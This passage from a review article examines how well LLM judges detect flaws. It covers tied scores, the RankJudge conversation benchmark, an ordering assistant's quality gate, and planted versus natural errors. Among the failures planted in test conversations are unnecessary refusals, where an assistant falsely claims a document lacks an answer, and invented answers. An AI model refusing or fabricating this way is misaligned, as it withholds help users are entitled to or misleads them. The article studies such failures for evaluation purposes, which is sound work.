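The best way to improve a judge depends on whether its misses are mostly ties or mostly wrong choices. Suppose two judges have the same detection rate, each scoring the original higher in 56% of pairs. The first ties on 40% and prefers the faulty version in 4%, so it is nearly always right when its scores differ. The second ties on 8% and prefers the faulty version in 36%, so it is not much better than guessing when its scores differ. A finer scale or a side-by-side comparison would probably help the first judge much more.

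When REFLECT's weakest judges missed a failure, they must nearly always have scored the two versions equally. Qwen3-32B did not score the original higher in any of the 140 reasoning pairs. Random variation in its scores would have put the original ahead dozens of times, so it must have given both versions the same scores in almost every pair. The same model caught 34.3% of the failures when it judged single steps without a rubric, so it could detect some of them, but not in a long record.

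For the better judges, we can set limits on how often choosing the higher-scored version would give the sound one. If every miss were a tie settled by a coin toss, choosing by gpt-oss-120b's scores would give the sound reasoning record 73% of the time. If no miss were a tie, the figure would be 45.7%, which is worse than chance. The equivalent ranges for the best judges are 55% to 77% on tool use and 48% to 74% on reports. Ties could therefore account for many of the misses, but even if they accounted for all of them, choosing by the best judge's scores would give the faulty version about a quarter of the time.

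The results from side-by-side judging suggest that many of the misses were ties. Landesberg had found that a judge can often tell apart two answers that it marks alike, and in REFLECT the pairwise runs were the strongest. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gives more precise figures. It tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot makes appropriate use of a user's history, using 403 matched pairs and the same strict rule. With separate scores from 1 to 5, five judges put the right answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied on 35.9%, and preferred the faulty answer in only about 1%. When they saw both answers together, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. Guessing on the ties would have raised the separate scores to only about 81%, so the judges could tell apart some of the answers they had scored equally.

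*OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a similar gap. On 500 pairs of candidate solutions, pairwise judging was 86% accurate and separate scoring was 59% accurate. The paper attributes the gap to leniency, because the judges recognised most of the correct solutions but also approved many wrong ones. When they approved both solutions in a pair, their verdicts gave no basis for choosing between them.

Ties can also hide the advantage of a better model, which may be one reason REFLECT's larger judges often trail smaller ones. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a judge called Flash ranked descriptions slightly more accurately than the smaller Flash-Lite, but scored them slightly less accurately. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs compared within a training checkpoint tied, whereas only 2.7% tied when it ranked them.

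When a judge picks the better of two answers, though, its choice doesn't always show that they differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between answers to which they gave almost the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale. Many of these verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. Guessing can't explain an accuracy of 89% on planted errors, so the problem doesn't undermine that result. It matters more when nobody knows which answer is better, because a forced choice looks equally decisive whether or not the judge has detected a difference.

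It is harder to tell how many of REFLECT's misses happened because the judge didn't notice the failure. Most of the published prompts tell the judge to return only its scores, so there is no explanation to check for the failure, as Doddapaneni and colleagues could. The single-step results are the best guide. Even when shown the edited step directly, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original no higher in about 44% of the reasoning pairs. The length of the record can't explain those misses. Some may be fair, because a repeated search is a minor fault in an agent that goes on to find what it needs. Others involved faults, such as invented statistics credited to a government agency, that should have lowered the agent's score on any reasonable scale.

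## Flaws in conversations, and rubrics with no category for them

In a conversation, a chatbot's answer can be accurate and well written and still fail because of something said earlier. Suppose a user says at the start that she has already read the methods section, and four turns later the chatbot goes through it again. A judge that reads only the later answer can't notice the mistake. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on such failures, planting each one in a single turn of a conversation.

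### Two conversations about one document

Each item in the test is a pair of conversations about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical study or a company's annual report. One conversation is sound, and in the other the assistant fails in exactly one turn. GPT-5.5 wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in every conversation.

| Failure | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs |
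|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Quietly changes an earlier claim, for example from "the primary factor" to "one of several factors" | 88 |
| Evasion | Gives plausible detail but not what the user asked for | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the key point among correct but minor ones | 30 |
| Invented answer | Answers confidently when the document has no answer | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a condition the user set early on | 79 |
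| No clarification | Picks one meaning of an ambiguous question instead of asking | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something the document states | 140 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so they differ in every sentence and are not matched pairs in the strict sense. Tang and colleagues chose this because a judge that sees two nearly identical texts can find the error by looking for the difference. They also gave the sound conversation the same opportunity to go wrong. If the planted failure is an invented answer, the user in the sound conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant admits that it doesn't know.

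However, the label is right only if the sound conversation really is sound. GPT-5.5 checked that each plan could work, that the failure appeared in its intended turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported every factual claim outside that turn. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Disorganised answers were the hardest failure to plant: 130 of the 174 attempts failed the second check, mostly because the answer was still too clear. When GPT-5.5 muddled the answer further, it tended to drop or distort a fact, which is a different failure.

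Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, since these can't show which judge is better. They read 120 of the remaining pairs and removed 17 that were mislabeled or ambiguous. Eleven of the 17 were cases of missing clarification, probably because people disagree about when a question is vague enough to need one. Only one person read each pair, and that person could see the judges' answers, so the check was not fully independent. The bad labels were concentrated among the hardest pairs, so the researchers also cut the hardest 5%, leaving 652.

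### Conversation, turn and type

The judge receives the document, both conversations and the definitions of the seven failures, and is told that the worse conversation has exactly one bad response. It gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the number of the flawed turn and the type of failure. For three-turn conversations, a random guess would be right one time in 42 (½ × ⅓ × ⅐), compared with one time in two if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

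One pair is about the 2010 annual report of Monsanto, the seed and weedkiller company. The user asks how the risks of its two businesses are connected. In the flawed turn, the assistant mentions competition, patents and the share of foreign sales, but never explains how these would hurt the company, for instance through farmers saving seed or rivals selling generic weedkiller. Of the 21 judges, 17 picked the right conversation, and 13 of those got full credit for also picking the right turn and type of flaw. GPT-5.5 preferred the flawed conversation, although it had written both.

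This pair didn't test whether judges could name the type of flaw, because every judge answered "evasion", and the weaker judges gave that answer most of the time. The worst of them named evasion about 42 percentage points more often than it occurred, while the strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was within 2 points on every type. In another pair, the assistant says it can't tell from a paper whether certain settings are learned during training, though the paper says they are not. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, found the right conversation and turn but called the failure evasion instead of unnecessary refusal, and got no credit. That seems harsh, since refusing a question is one way of evading it, and Tang and colleagues accept that the judge's answer was defensible.

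They don't publish success rates for each of the three parts across the whole test, so the Monsanto pair only illustrates how credit falls as the parts are combined. When they recalculated the ranking without the type, the gap between strong and weak judges narrowed, so having to name the type lowers weak judges' scores more than strong judges'. The order hardly changed, with about 11 of the 210 pairs of judges swapping places, by a rough calculation from the published rank correlation.

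### Ratings of the 21 judges

The results are ratings like those Wu and Aji used, but here each match is between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if it gets all three parts right, and otherwise the pair wins. A judge should succeed half the time on a pair with the same rating. The next table gives the ratings of seven judges and the success rates the formula predicts for two kinds of pair. The median rating is 849 for pairs with an unnecessary refusal or an invented answer, and 1525 for pairs with a missing clarification.

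| Judge | Rating | Refusal or invented answer | Missing clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | Over 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | Over 99% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 94% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

The percentages are rough because they leave out the pairs that every judge got right, and the test's project page, Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge*, describes the ratings as meaningful only as a ranking. The percentages still show that the kind of failure matters as much as the choice of judge. A judge can check an invented answer or a refusal against the document, but to catch a missing clarification it has to detect that the question could have meant something else.

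GPT-5.5 came second partly because it had written the conversations. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. Selvam and Ghosh found no sign that judges go easy on their own writing, but a model that has planted an evasion probably agrees with itself about what an evasion is, which would help it recognise one. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets, though it may have had a smaller advantage, since the researchers had used it to look for gaps in their list of failures.

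Opus 4.7 ranked below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues rewrote its prompt four times, adding hints about easily confused types, a forced comparison of candidate types, decision rules and a two-stage analysis, but it still did worse than Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.6. They attribute this to a change that lets Opus 4.7 decide how long to think. It wrote an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They advise developers to change judges rather than prompts, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. Their standard prompt also already asked for the analysis before the verdict, the change that had helped Mahmud's weaker judges most, so the rewrites could not gain from adding it.

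In a side experiment on 100 pairs, the judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversation over 4 points higher than the flawed one, while the three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher. The strong result probably depends on the prompt, which describes each of the seven failures and sets a maximum score of 6 for a conversation with even one clear failure, so the judge can lower the score for any failure it finds.

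### Rubrics written for the conversation

A developer who doesn't know in advance how a chatbot will fail can't write such a list. Scale AI, which evaluates models, had this problem with MultiChallenge, a test of whether chatbots follow instructions and stay consistent over several turns. Judges from GPT-4o's generation read the whole conversation with a general prompt and agreed very poorly with human raters. Scale AI suspected this was because the judge models themselves scored below 50% on the test. When it wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, agreement became fair. Gupta and Siegel report in *MultiChallenge Update* that they later switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because it matched human ratings better. They also revised about 54 of the tasks.

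Rubrics also help a little in judging the calls that agents make to outside tools. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), all the judges, whatever their size, levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on hard requests when they had no correct answer to compare with. A structured rubric added up to 6.5 points.

The language of the conversation is another source of error that a rubric may not fix. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa (a measure like Cohen's kappa, for more than two raters) of about 0.3 across languages. This measures how consistent the verdicts were, not how many errors the judges caught. A planted-error test would be fairly easy to extend to other languages, because a program can cut off the end of an answer or change its numbers without understanding the text.

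### An assistant that takes coffee orders

Planted failures can't show what happens to a judge's verdict inside a working product. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied natural errors in an ordering assistant that their company, Lumivate, has deployed for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The version they studied serves a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it.

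A program generated the test conversations, most with five to nine customer turns. A built-in judge then marked each one pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, gave its reasons, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate quality gate decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. A human analyst read the full conversations and the assistant's tool calls, and recorded a pattern only if the same problem came up repeatedly.

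In the first batch, the analyst found nine patterns and the automatic system had caught two. In the second batch, of 100 conversations, the human review confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. The study credits the gate with the two catches in the first batch, but the numbering places that batch (conversations 166 to 196) inside the second (166 to 265), where the gate failed no conversations. The two catches more likely came from a log that automatically records the judge's low scores.

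The samples are also small. The 95% interval is 6% to 55% for two out of nine, and 0% to 14% for none out of 23.

### Where the defects went

Zhang and colleagues counted 30 patterns across all their batches. The next table sorts them by kind and shows which category of the judge's rubric, if any, they could fall under.

| Kind of defect | Patterns | Matching category in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
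| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what "it" refers to | 8 | None |
| Wrong knowledge or misuse of tools | 8 | Partly intent |
| Tone and wording | 7 | Brand voice |
| Breaking the rules on confirmation or budget | 3 | None |
| Failing to recover, for example after a customer drops a request for a person | 2 | None |
| Allergens and items out of stock | 2 | None |

Half of the patterns had no category. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, remembers a dairy allergy, and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. To respond safely, the assistant has to compare the allergy with the drinks already in the cart. The system filed this kind of conversation under brand voice.

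In its notes on a set of 220 conversations, the judge reported a suspected bug in 125. A keyword search found that 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and 113 of the 114 were filed under brand voice. In the company's log of low scores, 43 of the 74 entries were also under brand voice. Anyone who used the log to assign repairs might have sent a fault in the ordering software to the people who write the assistant's replies.

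The gate failed none of the 220 conversations, because it did not use the judge's scores or notes. It fails a conversation only if the assistant crashes, gives no reply or breaks a fixed rule that the program checks at each turn. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, and in each of those the assistant had given no reply. The judge had written quality notes on another 144 conversations in that set, and the gate passed all of them.

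### Seeing, scoring and acting

These figures show three kinds of failure that a single miss rate combines. A judge fails to see a defect if its reasoning never mentions it. It fails to score the defect if it describes the problem but doesn't lower the relevant mark, as often happened in the FBI test. The system fails to act if the lower mark has no consequence.

Suppose the assistant adds a second latte that nobody ordered. If the judge writes that the conversation went smoothly, it needs a better model or more information, such as the contents of the cart before and after each turn. If it mentions the extra latte but passes every category, or can only mark down brand voice, the rubric needs a category for the cart. If the cart category fails but the gate still passes the conversation, the problem is in the gate, and a stronger judge would not fix it. A developer can tell these cases apart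 by planting the extra latte and checking the judge's note, its marks and the gate's decision separately.

Failing to act is the best documented of the three in the ordering assistant, because it follows from how the gate is built. The bad filing is also fairly clear. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the judge usually detected the defects but the system discarded its findings. The evidence for that is weaker, since nobody checked whether the 125 notes were correct.

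They also report that two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's notes. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 conversations, or 20%. The judge reported a suspected bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are comparable, only about a third of the notes could match a defect that either person found. The readers disagreed on eight conversations, and seven of those turned out to have real defects that one of them had missed. Even so, a gate that failed every conversation with a note would probably raise many false alarms.

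The same uncertainty affects their claim that judges catch problems within a single turn, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, but miss problems that develop over several turns. They rate how well the judge catches each kind of defect, from "medium" down to "none", but give no measured rates. They rate problems with carts and confirmations among the hardest to catch, yet nearly all the judge's notes are about carts and confirmations, so the ratings seem to describe the whole system rather than what the judge noticed.

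Zhang and colleagues propose adding categories for the cart, the rules, recovery and safety, letting those categories trigger a gate failure, and showing the judge how the cart changes from turn to turn. They predict that new categories alone would mostly improve how defects are classified, and that the judge would need the cart information to catch more of the defects that span several turns. They haven't tested either change. REFLECT's results give only limited support, because a rubric with fitting headings helped its judges assess reports but helped little with the reasoning steps in agent records.

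Shen and colleagues' correction doesn't work for a gate like this one, because it requires the judge to flag faulty items more often than sound ones. A gate that ignores quality flags both at the same rate. Here that rate is zero, so the gate would flag nothing whether 1% or 50% of the conversations were faulty.

All of this comes from one company's study of its own product, and the 23 defects in the second batch depend on one analyst's judgment. The generated conversations contain more cancellations and dietary complications than real ones would, so the system would probably catch a larger share of the problems that real customers have.

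## Planted errors compared with errors that models make unaided

A planted-error test measures how often a judge catches mistakes that someone chose to insert. Developers usually want to know how many mistakes the judge will miss in ordinary model output, and the test result may predict that poorly.

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort tests for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) by where the errors came from. Some tests use errors from a model's ordinary output, and others use errors written for the test. A third kind falls between these and creates conditions in which a model is likely to make errors, as Selvam and Ghosh did when they altered the passages a system reads. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score also depends on the test set, so it may not hold for another set.

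### Why testers plant errors

Someone who plants an error, for example by changing a 7 to a 9, knows where it is and what kind it is. A careful reader has to find natural errors, and texts that experts treat as correct can contain many mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, wanted to test judges of clinical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. They first considered using clinicians' notes as the correct versions, but their audit found that all 98 differed materially from the transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note.

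Planting also supplies kinds of error that models rarely make unaided. *EngTrace* (2025), which presents a set of engineering problems, found almost no conceptual errors in solutions with a correct final answer. It therefore planted a defect in each of 120 sound solutions. Half of the defects were one-digit slips, and half were misstated rules or formulas.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did the same for agents that read patient records and place medical orders. One planted fault deletes the laboratory check that should come before an order, and 38 test examples contain it. A rule-based checker found a missing laboratory check in only nine of 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted.

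Planting an error also gives the tester a correct original to compare with the faulty copy. Ghafouri subtracts the share of originals that judges flag from the share of faulty copies they flag. When six judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty runs in which the fault had left the answer unchanged. The difference for these faults was −0.01, so the judges couldn't detect them. When the judges saw the whole run, the difference for all faults was 0.75.

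### Too obvious, too odd, or not an error

Some planted errors are too easy to find. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for 180 planted errors in 60 documents. In the evaluations it completed, it found 75% of the absurd insertions but only 50% of the statements with reversed meanings. A test with only absurd insertions would therefore make the same model look much better.

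A detector may also respond to the style of the faulty text instead of the error. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), people wrote all the true articles and a language model wrote all the false ones. The researchers trained two small detectors on these, then had a model rewrite 290 true articles without changing any facts. One detector flagged 35% of the original true articles but every rewrite. The other flagged 59% of the rewrites and 89% of the false articles, so it was partly responding to the facts. Matched pairs reduce this risk, but an editing model can still leave a clumsy join, as one did in REFLECT.

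Planted errors can also be tidier than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators read faulty programs by students and by a language model. They took 84% of the model's programs for human work and rated the model's programs as more plausible than the students'. The model mostly made textbook mistakes, such as a wrong condition, whereas 28% of the students' programs fitted none of the named error categories. Asking people whether a planted error looks realistic is therefore a weak test of whether it resembles real errors.

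Finally, an edit may fail to create an error. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 of the attempts passed their checks. Most of the others left the fact somewhere in the note or made the note read unnaturally. Nearly a third of the facts they looked at appeared in more than one place.

### ReaLMistake: an alternative to artificial mistakes

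In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argued that artificial mistakes can't test error detection in realistic settings, and cited LLMBar as an example of a dataset that uses them. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 answers by GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Llama 2 70B, and all the errors in them are the models' own.

Errors that models make unaided are hard to collect. People disagree about whether a summary covers the important points, GPT-4 made few mistakes in school maths, and annotators can't reliably mark work that needs expert knowledge. Kamoi and colleagues therefore designed three tasks that were hard for the models but needed only high-school maths or facts from Wikipedia.

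In the first task, the model writes a maths word problem and its solution, following two to four requirements, such as including a particular number. In the second, it checks each part of a claim against passages from web pages. In the third, it answers a factual question, or calls it unanswerable if the question contains a false detail or needs information from after a given date. GPT-4 planted the false details, but they are errors in the questions, not in the answers that the judge checks.

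Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours marking the answers, or six minutes on each. One person marked each answer and a second verified it. They looked for faulty reasoning, failures to follow instructions, conflicts with the supplied text and factual errors. They dropped 3.8% of the answers as ambiguous or otherwise faulty. About 62% of GPT-4's answers and 80% of Llama's contained an error.

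Twelve models then judged the answers, each with four versions of the prompt. The table gives the average recall (the percentage of errors found) and precision (the percentage of flags that were right). The GPT-4 judge is the January 2024 version. The human figures in each row come from 35 answers.

| Answers by | Task | GPT-4: recall | GPT-4: precision | Claude 3 Opus: recall | Claude 3 Opus: precision | People: recall | People: precision |
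|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Writing maths problems | 59.5 | 88.9 | 35.9 | 94.9 | 81.8 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | Checking claims | 11.9 | 95.0 | 38.6 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 | Answerable or not | 12.6 | 88.2 | 26.4 | 74.9 | 86.4 | 95.0 |
| Llama 2 | Writing maths problems | 86.9 | 95.2 | 72.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | Checking claims | 54.8 | 92.6 | 32.6 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
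| Llama 2 | Answerable or not | 62.1 | 98.4 | 13.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two judges mostly failed by missing errors. GPT-4 missed 88% of the errors in the older version's claim checks, though nearly all of its flags were right. By a rough calculation from these figures, it flagged only 1% to 12% of the sound GPT-4 answers, depending on the task. Jin and Chen found the opposite with short functions, where the judging was strict.

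Kamoi and colleagues stress that many judges had a lower F1 than random guessing. That comparison is harsh because most of the answers are faulty, so a guesser who often says "error" will find many of them. When GPT-4 flagged an answer by the older GPT-4, it was right about 90% of the time, while a guesser would be right 62% of the time. Some weaker models found many errors but flagged answers unreliably. For example, Llama 2 13B found 81% of the errors in GPT-4's answers to the third task, but its flags were no more accurate than guesses.

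None of three attempts to improve detection worked on every task. The first took the majority of five verdicts from the same judge. GPT-4's F1 rose from 74.5 to 83.0 on the maths task but fell on the third task, and each figure came from only 50 answers. The second took a vote across three open models, each run with four prompts, and did worse than Llama 2 70B alone on every task. The third gave the judge written instructions to check each requirement in turn. This raised Claude 3 Opus's F1 by 14 points on GPT-4's maths problems but lowered it by 30 points on GPT-4's claim checks.

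These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all twelve judges date from early 2024 or before, and reasoning-trained models later found far more of the natural errors in ProcessBench than ordinary models did. ReaLMistake also falls between Belikova and Rykov's natural and synthetic groups. Kamoi and colleagues chose its tasks because models fail at them, and few users would ask for some of them, such as writing a maths problem that contains a particular phrase.

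### A test set whose errors had gone missing

Planted errors can disappear before the judge sees them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how this happened in a set of Turkish questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read a Wikipedia passage and wrote one faithful answer and one false one. Three judges, including GLM-5.2, then had to pick the faithful answer.

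The program used the same settings to write answers as to judge them, including a five-token limit on output. That was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut the false answers to about two words on average. Of the false answers, 81.0% were the start of a conversational phrase such as "of course", 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. None was usable, and where the two answers were identical, the judge had no correct choice.

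The results still looked convincing. GLM scored 64% on 500 Turkish items and 96% on English ones, a gap that had first appeared with 50 items. Ballı found a plausible cause in GLM's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. GLM's score rose from 61% to 100% when Gemini wrote the false answers instead of DeepSeek. This seemed to show that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing, but the program's code for Gemini had no five-token limit.

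Ballı found the fault only by reading the raw answers. After the repair, 98.8% of the false answers were valid, with an average length of 20 words, and GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's items too. The paper is inconsistent about what these scores measure, because its methods section defines them as agreement between two ways of labelling the same pair. But GLM's accuracy, which was reported separately, also rose from 84.5% to 99%.

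"Disappearance" and "distortion" in the paper's subtitle refer to the biases Ballı had measured. GLM's weakness in Turkish disappeared after the repair. A preference for answers with a bullet point was real, but its size depended on answer length. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version less than half the time when the answer had one or two words, and 81% of the time when it had at least 16 words.

Ballı relates the fault to the test oracle, a software-testing term for any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. If a program plants an error by a fixed rule, comparing the text before and after shows whether the edit happened. Ballı had a program change the first number in 30 of 50 Turkish sentences and leave the other 20 unchanged, and a simple comparison identified all 20. If a language model writes a false answer freely, no such comparison shows whether the answer is actually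 false.

The demonstration was bound to succeed because an identical copy is easy to find. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of false answers that were copies, and a word count would have caught most of the rest. The two methods therefore differ less than Ballı suggests. A comparison also can't show that a changed sentence is wrong. In software testing, for example, an equivalent mutant is a changed program that still behaves like the original.

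### Checking a set before using it

Ballı recommends three checks for every combination of generating model, language and prompt, before anyone calculates results:

1. Read 15 to 20 of the generated answers in full.
2. Report their average length.
3. Report how many are copies of the correct answer, and how many are conversational openings or fragments of fewer than three words.

If more than a single-digit percentage is malformed, the tester should repair that part of the set or leave it out.

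If a share *p* of the items is faulty, a tester has to read *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) items to have a chance *C* of seeing at least one faulty one. For a 99% chance, that is 13 items if 30% are faulty, but 90 if 5% are. A tester who reads 20 items has a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of items. A fault of that size caused half of the apparent misses in Mahmud's original set.

Large sets need automatic checks as well. For *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 70,000 faulty translations of mathematical statements into a formal language. About 56,000 of them compiled, and a second model confirmed the labels of 52,521, so about a quarter of the attempts failed. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on medical answers, a model judge checks that each planted error is of the intended type, could change the diagnosis or treatment, and fits the text around it. Programmatic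 checks and clinicians provide further review.

Using a model to check the planted errors can make the test too easy, because the model can approve only the errors it detects and is most likely to reject the ones that models find hardest. A person could check for this by reading a sample of the rejected items.

None of these checks shows whether the planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests this by cutting off a model's reasoning just before its first mistake and having an error-planting program produce 10,000 faulty versions of the next step. The model's own mistake was nearly always among them. For Qwen2.5, the program had a probability above 15% of producing the exact mistake in 70% of the solutions. This method works only when mistakes are short enough to match exactly. Training models on these planted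 errors still did not teach them to correct themselves.

### Which kind is harder to find

Few studies test the same judges on both kinds of error. Mahmud's judges missed planted errors less often than natural ones, and two other comparisons had similar results. One of Fox and colleagues' judges scored 0.94 at rating a faulty clinical note below its correct version (0.5 is chance) when the researchers had planted the errors. It scored 0.83 on MEDEC, a collection of errors curated by physicians, though these weren't a model's own mistakes either. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot false citations, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the altered citations but only 66% of those that a language model had generated.

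Other results show little or no gap. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests whether models notice contradictions between documents, and they recognised natural and synthetic ones about equally often. But it has only 27 natural cases, with margins of error as large as 20 points, so a gap as large as the one in *HALLMARK* is hard to rule out. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 conference reviews, but it had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, only about one flag in fourteen would be correct.

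In the CriticGPT study, by contrast, people had more trouble finding the hand-inserted bugs than the natural ones. Contractors had tried to make the inserted bugs subtle, and the natural bugs were ones that a person had already noticed.

Whether planted errors seem harder or easier to catch than natural ones therefore depends on how the tester obtained both sets. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors, 60 of them easy to notice, and a judge catches 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the rest. If the natural set comes from users' complaints, it will contain mostly easy errors, and the judge will catch about 80%. If annotators read everything, as they did for ReaLMistake, the judge will catch 60%. A planted set on which the same judge catches 70% would seem harder than the errors from complaints but easier than the errors found by annotators.

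A planted error can clash with the text around it, which may be why Mahmud's mutants were easier to catch. Natural errors also come in groups, while most tests with planted errors put only one in each answer. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most judges counted too many errors in reports where experts had marked fewer than six, and too few where experts had marked more. With planted errors, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one.

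A tester can correct for one difference between planted and natural errors, the mix of error types. The best of Fox and colleagues' judges scored about 0.94 when something had been added to a note or altered, and 0.63 when something was missing. In published audits of software-drafted notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. Weighting the two scores by those shares gives between 0.67 and 0.77, compared with 0.94 on a test without omissions. The calculation assumes that the judge does as well on natural errors of each type as on planted ones, and a tester can check that only with a sample of natural errors.
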